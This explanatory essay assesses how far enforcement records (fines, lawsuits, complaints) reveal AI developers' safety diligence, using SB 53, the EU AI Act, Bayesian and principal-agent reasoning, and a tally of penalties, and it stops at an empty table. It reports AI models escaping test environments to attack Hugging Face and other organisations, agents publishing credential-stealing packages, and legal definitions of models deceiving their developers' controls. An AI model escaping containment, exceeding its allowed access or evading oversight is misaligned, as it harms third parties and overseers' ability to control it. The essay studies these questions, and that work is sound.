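# Fines, Lawsuits and Complaints as Evidence of AI Developers' Safety Diligence

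## What enforcement records and safety diligence are

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each decides, mostly out of public view, how hard to test a model before release, how closely to watch it afterwards, how well to guard it against theft and what to do when something goes wrong. Outsiders can more easily see a company's enforcement record, which is the public record of complaints, investigations, lawsuits, settlements, judgments and fines involving it. Officials, researchers and journalists often use that record as a proxy for how careful the company is, since they can't observe this directly.

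They cannot observe safety diligence, the care a developer takes inside the firm to find, reduce and respond to the risks of its systems. Diligence consists of conduct, such as how long engineers spend trying to make a model misbehave and whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts at night. How much an enforcement record can reveal about such conduct depends on what goes into the record and who put it there.

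### Compliance, outcomes and promises

Safety diligence is different from obeying the law. In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), requires developers to report certain incidents. But state officials said the breach fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The escape therefore did not count against OpenAI under that reporting rule, whatever it shows about the company's containment. SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a short report with each new model, listing among other things the languages the model supports. A large developer that leaves out the list risks a penalty,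 even if it tested the model well.

Good outcomes are a poor guide to diligence because a careless company can be lucky. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it. Within months, a criminal uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. If no criminal had misused the model, the company would have been just as careless, but there would have been no damage and no lawsuit.

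Most leading developers also make commitments in a published safety framework, a policy on how the firm assesses severe risks and what it does when they reach set levels. A firm can do less than its framework says, or more. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers in its AI Safety Index, looked for policies on reporting serious incidents and found no information at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI nevertheless told the institute in a survey that it had formal incident response plans, escalation thresholds and staff on call. That is the company's own account, and it concerns responding to incidents more than reporting them, but if it is accurate, OpenAI was doing a fair amount that its published policies did not show. Complaints under SB 53 allege the opposite, that a firm has not kept a promise it made.

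### From a failure to a fine

A failure that ends in a fine passes through several hands on the way, and each establishes something different.

| Stage | Who acts | What the stage establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Nobody yet | Nothing that anyone can cite |
| Discovery | The firm, a victim or a researcher | One party believes that something went wrong |
| Complaint or disclosure | A complainant, or the firm itself | An allegation, or an admission of the facts the firm chose to give |
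| Investigation | A regulator or prosecutor | Officials have questions |
| Lawsuit or charge | A plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor | A formal claim, which the firm may contest |
| Settlement | Both sides | Terms on which both preferred to stop, often with no admission |
| Judgment or decision | A court or regulator | A breach of a particular rule, to that forum's standard of proof |
| Fine | A court or regulator | How serious the breach was on that law's own scale |
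| Appeal | A higher court | Whether the finding and the amount stand |

Incidents can be missing from enforcement records from the start because developers don't always report them to regulators. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes three incidents from the summer of 2026. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, the public package registry for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A breach of an Australian government health portal followed in June, and the Hugging Face attack in July. OpenAI reported the July incident to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI regulation. It did not report the May incident and has not said whether it reported the June one.

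The Hugging Face case has progressed only slightly since then. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. No authority in Brussels has yet found that either company did anything wrong, and the public knows of the incidents largely because both companies disclosed them.

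*Article 101* of the EU's AI Act sets out how the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models. The Commission first sends the company its preliminary findings and hears its answer, so a headline about "preliminary findings" describes an accusation. The Commission then sets the fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so the amount in a headline may not be final.

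Private lawsuits usually end before a judge or jury rules on what the defendant did. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable injury claims in the United States settle before judgment.

### Three legal tests

When a court or regulator rules, the legal test it applies determines whether it examines how careful the firm was.

A negligence claim does require the injured person to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under US tort law, the mostly judge-made law that lets injured people sue for compensation, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. Courts draw on precedent and expert opinion, and they treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards as strong evidence against the defendant. One hypothetical case that van der Merwe and colleagues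 described in 2024 comes close to what later happened at OpenAI. In it, researchers assessing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, and the worm exploits a weakness in the company's containment and escapes. Liability in that case would depend on whether the company took reasonable precautions, which is very nearly a question about diligence.

A negligence trial examines only the precautions against one kind of injury to one set of people. A jury that finds a chatbot's safeguards for suicidal users inadequate learns nothing about how the firm protects its models from theft. Some cases end before anyone examines precautions, because the judge decides that the harm was unforeseeable. This can easily happen when a third party misused the model.

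Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm even if it took all due care. Courts apply this rule to only a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and are reluctant to add more. Liability for defective products is also partly strict, to an extent that varies by state, and in 2024 it was still unsettled whether courts would treat AI models as products. A strict liability judgment establishes that the activity caused the harm, but the court does not examine whether the firm was careful.

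What a regulator must prove to establish breach of a statutory duty depends on the statute. An official can prove that a company missed a reporting deadline from the dates alone. Most of SB 53's penalties don't require carelessness, although the law excuses a false statement that the developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Under the AI Act, the Commission may fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement, so it has to reach some view on fault. But the infringement could be an incomplete answer to a request for documents, which is very different from negligence in testing models.

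The tests also overlap. If a firm broke a statute meant to prevent the harm that followed, a court will often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. The court can then find the firm negligent with little separate inquiry into how it worked. Courts typically treat compliance with the statute as necessary for avoiding liability, but not sufficient.

### The rules that produce records on AI developers

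SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

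The definition of such an incident in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has four parts:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or tampering with them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, through a few listed routes;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
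- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, outside tests designed to provoke it, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three categories require somebody to have suffered harm already, so an attack as serious as the one on Hugging Face could fall outside them. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments confined some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and also cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. It is now $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The California Legislature addressed diligence in the preamble's statement of intent, which says that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking "due care". The enforceable sections contain no general duty of that kind.

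This may change. A state executive order called for widening the definition to cover loss-of-control incidents, and on 18 November 2026 California published recommendations for further legislation, as reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws shorten the reporting window to 72 hours, according to a comparison by the evaluation group METR.

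In Europe, the AI Act has bound providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Providers of the most advanced models must assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require safety measures, order a model off the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. California's maximum fine for the same lapse is $1 million per violation, so the size of a fine depends more on the statute and the firm's revenue than on how careful the firm was.

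According to guidance from the European Commission, its AI Office's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, with formal powers, such as fines, kept for cases where dialogue is not enough. A firm that fixes a weak testing programme after such a dialogue may never have a public finding against it. The scope of the duty to report serious incidents is also uncertain. The Act's definition of a serious incident dates from a draft that covered AI products but not the models underneath them, and the "serious harm to property" it mentions appears to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, but as the Institute for Law & AI points out, the guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

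Older and broader laws also produce enforcement records. Data protection law governs how a developer collects, uses and secures personal data. The Most important example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million. A fine for training on data without a legal basis is evidence about a firm's privacy practices, but has little bearing on whether it tests for dangerous capabilities. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In a deception case, the agency compares what a company told customers with what it delivered, and does not have to prove intent or carelessness. Laws on online platforms can also apply to AI. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act after manipulated sexual images appeared there.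 Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) mentions this case, which concerns the Grok chatbot. Anyone who can show an injury and trace it to the developer can also sue under tort law.

A few newer statutes require something closer to diligence. California's "Adam's Law", signed in September 2026, requires companies that let children use companion chatbots to carry out and document a risk assessment before launch and to maintain a protocol for users in crisis, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. A company that breaks such a rule has failed to look for harm or to prepare for it, so a violation would be stronger evidence about its care than most violations are.

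### Who relies on these records, and why

Regulators consult a firm's past violations when they decide whom to inspect and how severely to punish. Researchers use cases because they are easy to count. Organisations that rate developers need something to compare across firms that publish very different amounts of information. Insurers ask for a claims history before they price liability cover, and investors read about pending litigation in company filings. They can all use this record without believing that it measures care especially well, because it is available and outsiders can check it.

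Better evidence exists, but the firms hold most of it, along with much of the expertise needed to interpret it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as an attempt to get some of this evidence out of the firms, so that policymakers need not choose between regulating too early on thin evidence and waiting too long. So far the law provides evidence mainly to the state. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and the public will get only an anonymised, aggregated annual summary, starting in 2027. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. In Europe, companies that have signed the AI Act's voluntary code of practice send their full model reports to the AI Office and publish a summary only where assessing or mitigating systemic risk requires one.

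Even state regulators see only part of a developer's safety work. Under California's SB 53, a developer reporting an incident must give the date, a brief description, the reasons it meets the legal definition, and whether the model was in use inside the company. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services power to order a technical investigation afterwards. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor will check whether the company followed its own framework and the procedures in the statute, but not whether its models are safe.

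## How far a record should change a judgement about a firm

Judging a developer by its enforcement record means inferring a cause from its effect. A fine may result from carelessness, but also from bad luck, heavy use of the product or an unusually active regulator. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much weight the fine deserves.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

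The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A 50% chance that a firm is careless means odds of 1 to 1, and a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. The observer starts with prior odds, based on everything known before the record appeared, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

posterior odds of carelessness = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a given record if the firm is careless, divided by its probability if the firm is careful. A ratio of 1 does not change the observer's opinion of the firm. If the ratio is below 1, the observer should think better of the firm, even though the record is a fine or a lawsuit.

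To estimate the ratio, one has to know how records come about. The number a firm can expect in a year is roughly a product of four quantities:

expected records = exposure × failure rate × detection rate × pursuit rate

Exposure is the amount of activity that could go wrong, measured for example in users or test runs. The failure rate is the number of serious failures per unit of exposure. The detection rate is the share of failures that anyone discovers, and the pursuit rate is the share of discovered failures that lead to a complaint, a case or a fine. Only the failure rate directly reflects the care a firm takes to prevent harm. Exposure depends largely on commercial success, and the pursuit rate depends largely on the budgets and priorities of regulators and lawyers. The detection rate depends partly on how hard the firm searches for its own failures, which is also a form of diligence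 but makes its record longer.

Suppose a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful firm has a 10% chance of a serious failure in a given year, and a careless one has a 30% chance. Each failure has a 20% chance of being discovered, and every discovered failure leads to a public record. The chance of a record that year is then 2% for a careful firm and 6% for a careless one. A record is three times as likely if the firm is careless (a likelihood ratio of 3), so it raises the probability of carelessness from 50% to 75%.

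A careful firm has a 98% chance of a year without a record, and a careless firm has a 94% chance. These chances are close because most failures at either kind of firm stay hidden. The likelihood ratio for a clean year is 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96, so the probability of carelessness falls only to about 49%. About 26 clean years would be needed to cancel out one record.

Now suppose the careful firm searches its own systems hard and discloses what it finds, so that 80% of its failures come to light, while the careless firm's figure stays at 20%. The careful firm now has an 8% chance of a record, and the careless firm 6%. The likelihood ratio drops to 0.75, and a record *lowers* the probability of carelessness to about 43%. If 60% of the careful firm's failures came to light, a record would leave the probability unchanged. In general, a record counts against a firm only if carelessness raises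 the failure rate by a larger factor than care raises the detection rate.

Baseless complaints weaken the evidence too. If every firm also has a 5% chance each year of attracting one, and the observer can't tell baseless complaints from sound ones, a record raises the probability that the firm is careless to only 61%.

| Assumptions | Chance of a record if careful | Chance of a record if careless | Likelihood ratio | Probability of carelessness after a record | After a clean year |
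|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of failures come to light at both firms | 2% | 6% | 3 | 75% | 49% |
| All failures come to light at both firms | 10% | 30% | 3 | 75% | 44% |
| 60% at the careful firm, 20% at the careless one | 6% | 6% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 80% at the careful firm, 20% at the careless one | 8% | 6% | 0.75 | 43% | 51% |
| 20% at both, plus baseless complaints | 6.9% | 10.7% | 1.55 | 61% | 49% |

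If the detection rate is the same for both kinds of firm, it cancels out of the likelihood ratio for a record, but not out of the ratio for a clean year. Better detection therefore mainly makes clean records more meaningful. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) includes the extreme case. In its model, private regulators choose whether to invest in good tools and staff, and a regulator that doesn't invest catches no unsafe firms. Clean records are worthless as evidence under such a regulator because every firm it oversees has one.

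The conclusion also depends on the observer's prior. An observer who began with a 10% suspicion of carelessness would reach only 25% after seeing the same record that brought the first observer to 75%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence from a fine is and still disagree about whether the firm is careless.

### Why counts need a denominator

The example has so far held exposure fixed, but developers differ greatly in size. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, assumes that the number of accidents grows in proportion to the number of tokens (small chunks of text) a model handles. If that is roughly right, a popular product will have more incidents than an equally safe but obscure one.

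Suppose a large firm runs 100 products, each with the same risks as the single product in the example, and that 20% of failures come to light whether the firm is careful or careless. A careful firm would average two records a year, and a careless one six. If the probability of carelessness again starts at 50%, two records in a year lower it to about 13%, three lower it to 32%, and four raise it to about 60%. A careless firm with only one product would have a 94% chance of no record. Ranking firms by raw counts would therefore usually make the careful large firm look worse than the careless small one.

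Most published counts of AI incidents are of this raw kind. Among incidents since 2015 that involve the ten most frequently reported developers, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 14% to OpenAI and 10% to Meta. It doesn't divide these figures by use, and the developer is unknown for almost half of all reported incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet. But the databases behind that count rely on media coverage, so they over-represent large, English-speaking firms. We would expect a careless firm to rank near the top, as OpenAI does, but we would expect the same of a careful firm with hundreds of millions of users.

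What a public record shows can depend as much on the publisher's habits as on the firms'. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public disclosures about AI agents, meaning systems that act through software tools. A single website supplied 75 of the 336 records in their main sample. Excluding those 75 raises the share of records that involved actual harm from 24% to 31%. Kumar and colleagues warn against estimating failure rates from the registry, because it has no figures on how many agents are in use.

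Reported incidents can increase while the rate of harm falls, if use grows faster than harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when users sought support. One public database held two matching incidents for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Over the same period, the estimated number of conversations that went badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the total number in which users sought this support rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The share that went badly fell from about 60% to 33%. These estimates extend OpenAI's own figures to every other chatbot, and the estimated probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell is only 59%. Even so, anyone who counted only incidents would have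 concluded with some confidence that chatbots were getting more dangerous.

Lawsuits show a similar pattern. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an insurance report by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), the yearly number of suits involving generative AI roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while business spending on access to the leading models grew 25-fold. Suits per dollar spent therefore fell to about 12% of their 2023 level. Business spending is a questionable denominator, since most of the incidents counted in the report involve consumers. The number of suits also depends on how interested lawyers are in AI.

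The right denominator depends on the failure. For harmful advice, it might be the number of conversations on the subject. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from inside an internal evaluation, so the right denominator in that case is the number and length of such tests, not the number of users.

### Holmström's informativeness principle

The economist Bengt Holmström studied a closely related problem in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). An employer or insurer, the "principal", depends on the effort of an "agent" but can't observe it. The principal sees an outcome, *x*, and can tie the agent's pay to it. Holmström concluded that tying pay to a further signal, *y*, as well helps if and only if *y* adds information about the agent's effort beyond what *x* provides. This is now called the informativeness principle.

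In symbols, *y* is useless when the joint probability of the two observations, given effort *a*, splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a)

Effort appears only in the factor *h*, which does not depend on *y*. So once the principal knows *x*, learning *y* does not help to distinguish one level of effort from another. In a later lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström restated the result for an agent who chooses between high and low effort. In that case, the best pay scheme depends on an outcome only through its likelihood ratio, the same quantity used in Bayes' rule.

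Holmström's example of a useless signal comes from insurance. A householder's precautions may make a burglary less likely without affecting how much a burglar takes. The burglary is then evidence about the precautions, but the size of the loss adds nothing. The same can hold for AI developers. If care affects only the chance of a breach, and the number of people hurt depends on luck, then that number adds no evidence about the firm's care beyond the breach itself. The size of the harm is informative if care also limits the damage, for instance because a careful firm shuts down a faulty model within the hour.

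An official finding on the cause of an AI incident is valuable because it can help separate a firm's carelessness from factors outside its control. In another of Holmström's examples, a machine can break down because of a part that a repairman maintains or one outside his control. An owner who learns which part failed can write a better contract than one who knows only that the machine stopped. Evidence about other firms can help too. If a new kind of attack gets past every developer's safeguards in the same week, a breach at one of them is weaker evidence of carelessness there.

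The principle holds under certain conditions. The agent must dislike risk, both sides must be able to observe the signal, and it must cost nothing to obtain and use. Holmström's original proof also assumes that a contract which deters slightly lower effort will deter every other kind of slacking. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, showed what goes wrong otherwise. Their illustration is an employee who might shirk, but who is more tempted to spend the firm's money on a pet project. Records of office hours are informative about shirking. They are worthless to an employer whose real problem is the pet project, because the employee works on it at the office. To be of use, a signal must distinguish the desired conduct from whatever the agent is actually tempted to do instead. (Chaigneau and colleagues found that even a signal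 which distinguishes it from every alternative can lack value, but only by coincidence.)

A fine for late paperwork is weak evidence that a developer skips tests for dangerous capabilities, because a firm can skip those tests and still file on time.

Noise does not make a signal worthless. Holmström proved that any informative signal has some value, however noisy it is, provided it is free. But noise does reduce the weight that the signal should carry. In a simple version of the model, where pay rises in a straight line with measured performance, the best share of that performance to pass on to the agent is

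α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

Here *r* is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the noise, and *c″* measures how quickly extra effort becomes more costly. If *r* and *c″* both equal 1, raising the variance from 1 to 4 cuts the share from a half to a fifth. The share falls because a risk-averse agent wants compensation for pay that swings with luck. An observer who is only forming an opinion of a firm doesn't have to pay that compensation, but should still give a noisy record less weight, as the baseless complaints in the worked example showed.

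Classifying incidents also adds noise to AI incident data. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers rated the severity of harm in the same ten incident reports. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents is a small sample, but a ranking of developers by the severity of their incidents would depend on judgements like these.

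### Rare catastrophes

The failures that worry people most about advanced AI may not have happened at any firm yet. If so, outsiders can judge only by a run of years without a catastrophe, and simple statistics show that this is weak evidence that a firm is safe.

If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest *p* compatible with seeing no events, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, it is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this "rule of three", which they took from the statistician Hanley. Surgeons were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. A surgeon with 100 such operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not one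 of 2%.

AI developers have only a few years of records, far fewer than the number of operations in a surgeon's record. The shortcut works for *n* above 30, so five clean years require the exact formula, which gives an upper bound of 45% on the yearly risk. Pooling four clean years from each of five developers gives 20 developer-years and lowers the bound to 14%, but only if all five firms run the same risk, which is what someone comparing them wants to find out. Showing that the yearly risk is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean developer-years.

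Counting conversations instead of years makes *n* enormous, but a million conversations without a disaster would still give a bound of three in a million, which allows 3,000 disasters in a billion conversations. The bound also requires the trials to be independent and alike. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), a proposal for certifying systems before release, explicitly assumes independent test inputs drawn from a fixed distribution that matches real use. Conversations with one model all use the same weights, so they may share the same hidden flaw. Next year's model will be a different system with different abilities, and its users will have had another year to learn how to misuse it.

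The rule of three also assumes that someone would have noticed the event. That is reasonable for a disaster with many deaths, but a theft of model weights could go unnoticed. If only 20% of thefts are discovered, the upper bound on the true rate is 15/n instead of 3/n.

A record without catastrophes is weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose a careful developer has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a one in a hundred chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the probability that a developer is careless from 50% to about 48%. A single catastrophe would raise it from 50% to about 91%, but that evidence would come too late to prevent the harm.

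Small harms are a guide to large ones only if the two have common causes. A firm that rushes its releases may produce both a chatbot that gives bad legal advice and a model that escapes from a test environment. But the first failure depends mostly on training and the second on computer security, and different teams often handle them. Tsoy's model, which links accidents to the amount of safety training data, covers only lower-impact errors and expressly excludes catastrophic risks.

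Even strong evidence that a firm is careless about everyday harms can be weak evidence that it is careless about catastrophes. As a rough illustration, if 60% of firms that are careless about everyday harms are also careless about catastrophes, compared with 40% of firms that are careful about everyday harms, then a record that raises the probability of everyday carelessness from 50% to 75% raises the probability of carelessness about catastrophes only from 50% to 55%.

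Frequency and severity of harm can also move in opposite directions. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though they have only three yearly data points and their index mixes actual harms with misuse that companies blocked. Over roughly the same period, the worst cases went from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. Holmström's lecture discusses an older example, the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. He thinks BP's push for its exploration arm to be more aggressive was probably one of the causes. BP could easily measure successful exploration but not safety. A slightly late repair to a backup system seems to carry hardly any risk and would usually not appear in a public record.

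### When repeated records become strong evidence

Enforcement records have advantages over most of what outsiders can see. A developer writes its own safety framework and answers surveys about itself, but courts write the judgments against it. A clean record is also hard to fake if people who are harmed can sue. Plaintiffs and prosecutors are motivated to look for what a firm would rather hide, and the firm has good reason to contest a weak claim. A finding that survives this process has withstood more scrutiny than what the company publishes voluntarily.

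There is also reason to think that care measurably reduces failures. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from models of similar ability and age. The results varied dramatically between companies, apparently in large part because their safeguards differed. If carelessness multiplies failures by ten instead of three, records are much stronger evidence than in the worked example.

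Records that are weak evidence individually can together become strong evidence, because the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. With the original numbers, a record in one year gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of carelessness. Records in two different years give 9 to 1, and records in three give 27 to 1, or a probability of 96%. Clean years reduce the probability only slightly, from 90% to 87% for a firm with records in two years out of ten.

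This multiplication assumes, among other things, that the records concern separate failures. Kumar and colleagues found that 115 of their 602 candidate records were duplicates. One event can also lead to many lawsuits, and twenty suits about one leak are evidence of only one leak.

Careful firms may fail less often but find and disclose more of their failures. If the second effect outweighs the first, they will have more records than careless firms, and an observer who treats each record as a sign of carelessness will grow more confident in the wrong conclusion as records accumulate. For example, if a record is 0.75 times as likely for a careless firm as for a careful one, five independent records should lower the probability of carelessness from 50% to 19%. An observer who assumed a record was three times as likely for a careless firm would raise it to above 99%.

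A second record is weaker evidence of carelessness if the first made it more likely for reasons unrelated to the firm's care. Suppose publicity about a first case attracts imitators, raising the yearly chance of a baseless complaint from 5% to 30%. The first record still raises the probability of carelessness to 61%, but the second raises it only to 63%.

This reasoning also assumes that the firm stays much the same. If a developer rebuilds its testing programme after a fine, the fine is evidence only about the firm as it was before. If it instead starts managing its record, for example by settling early to avoid findings, the likelihood ratio changes for all later evidence. When these assumptions do hold, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of distinct failures. On the figures above, three unrelated failures in three different years justify odds of 27 to 1, while thirty lawsuits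 over a single failure justify only 3 to 1.

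## What AI developers have been penalised for

Enforcement records are evidence of carelessness only if they concern the kind of care being assessed. Exam designers call this content validity, and by that standard a spelling test is no guide to a pupil's arithmetic. Most of the large penalties on AI developers so far concern how they obtained data, which is only loosely related to how they test, monitor and secure their models.

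### The count so far

*Tech companies hit by $3.5B AI-related fines* (2026), published in June by the cybersecurity company Surfshark, lists ten fines and settlements since 2022, involving seven companies and worth a little over $3.5 billion. Two settlements make up 81% of the money. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites, and Meta settled for $1.4 billion with the state of Texas over facial recognition. The other cases involve Google ($291 million), Apple ($250 million), the facial-recognition company Clearview AI (four fines totalling $105 million), Amazon ($25 million) and OpenAI (a $17 million fine that an Italian court has since annulled). Surfshark classifies nine of the ten cases as being about data used to train AI. The tenth is Apple's settlement of claims that it had oversold what its AI could do.

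The inclusion rules partly explain this pattern. Surfshark looked for formal action over the training or marketing of AI systems, with a named company and a definite sum. A fine for a model that escaped its test environment might not qualify, so the list can't show that regulators never punish such failures. Surfshark also counted each authority separately, so Clearview's four fines for one database of scraped faces make up four of the ten cases. Counting them as one case would leave seven, six of them about training data.

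Court documents and press reports confirm the largest sums, but they also show that "training data" is a loose description. The largest AI penalty to date, Anthropic's settlement, concerns how the company acquired and stored books, although Surfshark calls it a penalty for training AI on pirated books. An earlier ruling in the case had found that the training itself was fair use, which US copyright law permits. The judge found it unlawful that Anthropic had saved more than seven million pirated books in a "central library" that it would not necessarily use for training, as The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* reported. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) approved the deal in July, but opponents have since filed several appeals, according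 to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

The Meta case is older and further from today's AI models. According to Anadolu Agency, Texas sued under a 2009 state law over a Facebook feature that suggested whom to tag in a photograph. The state argued that the feature had captured the facial geometry of millions of people without their consent, and that Meta had used the data to train facial-recognition systems. Meta shut the feature down, deleted more than a billion face templates and settled, and like Anthropic it did not admit wrongdoing.

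France's competition authority found that Google had broken commitments to news publishers about paying for their content. The case involved AI because Google had trained its Bard chatbot on that content without telling the publishers. Amazon's penalty concerned its keeping of children's Alexa voice recordings for years. None of these cases required a decision on whether a developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities, monitors them after release or protects their weights from theft.

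### Penalties closer to safety

One fine, issued too late for Surfshark's count, has somewhat more to do with safety. On 3 July 2026, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ruled against the company behind Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* describes the decision as covering both transparency and the safeguarding of minors. Protecting children from a companion chatbot is part of safety diligence, but the Garante also objected that the privacy notice was vague about training and remained in English for more than a year after the Italian service launched. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported a fine of €158,000 in *Character.AI 因数据和未成年人保护问题在意大利被罚 15.8 万欧元* (2026).

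The case that reveals most about diligence has so far produced no fine that would belong in a count of fines against AI developers. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X used xAI's Grok chatbot to undress real people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X had filed three annual risk reports under that law and had not assessed Grok in any of them. It also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. If these accounts are right, they are about as direct as outside evidence on diligence gets, because they concern how many people were looking for harm and whether the company had considered the product a risk at all.

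Regulators responded quickly. Jahangir (2026), in *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X*, counted at least eight countries that had taken some action by late January. But the European Commission had still not decided its case in early December, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had imposed no fine by October, when The News International published *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Virginia and Oregon sued in November, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026). The EU did fine X €120 million in December 2025, but *EU accepts Musk’s proposed changes to X* (Anews, 2026) explains that the fine concerned misleading verification ticks, poor advertising records and researchers' access to data, not Grok.

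A Dutch court did examine the safeguards. In March 2026 it ordered xAI and X to stop Grok from producing such images, with a penalty of €100,000 a day for each defendant that failed to comply. The companies had assured Offlimits, the Dutch organisation that brought the case, that Grok could no longer make them. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits used Grok that same day to turn a single photograph of a real person into a sexualised video. The judges concluded that there was reasonable doubt about the safeguards. Their finding concerns how well a protection worked, so it is much closer to diligence than anything in the $3.5 billion. But at the time the court only threatened a fine, with a ceiling of €10 million according to The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent*, so a tally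 of money paid would leave the finding out.

### Penalties beside safety grades

Another way to check validity is to compare the penalties with an assessment that tries to measure safety practices directly. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release and protection for whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six results, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F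 is 0.

| Developer | Grade | Score | Penalties in Surfshark's count |
|---|---|---|---|
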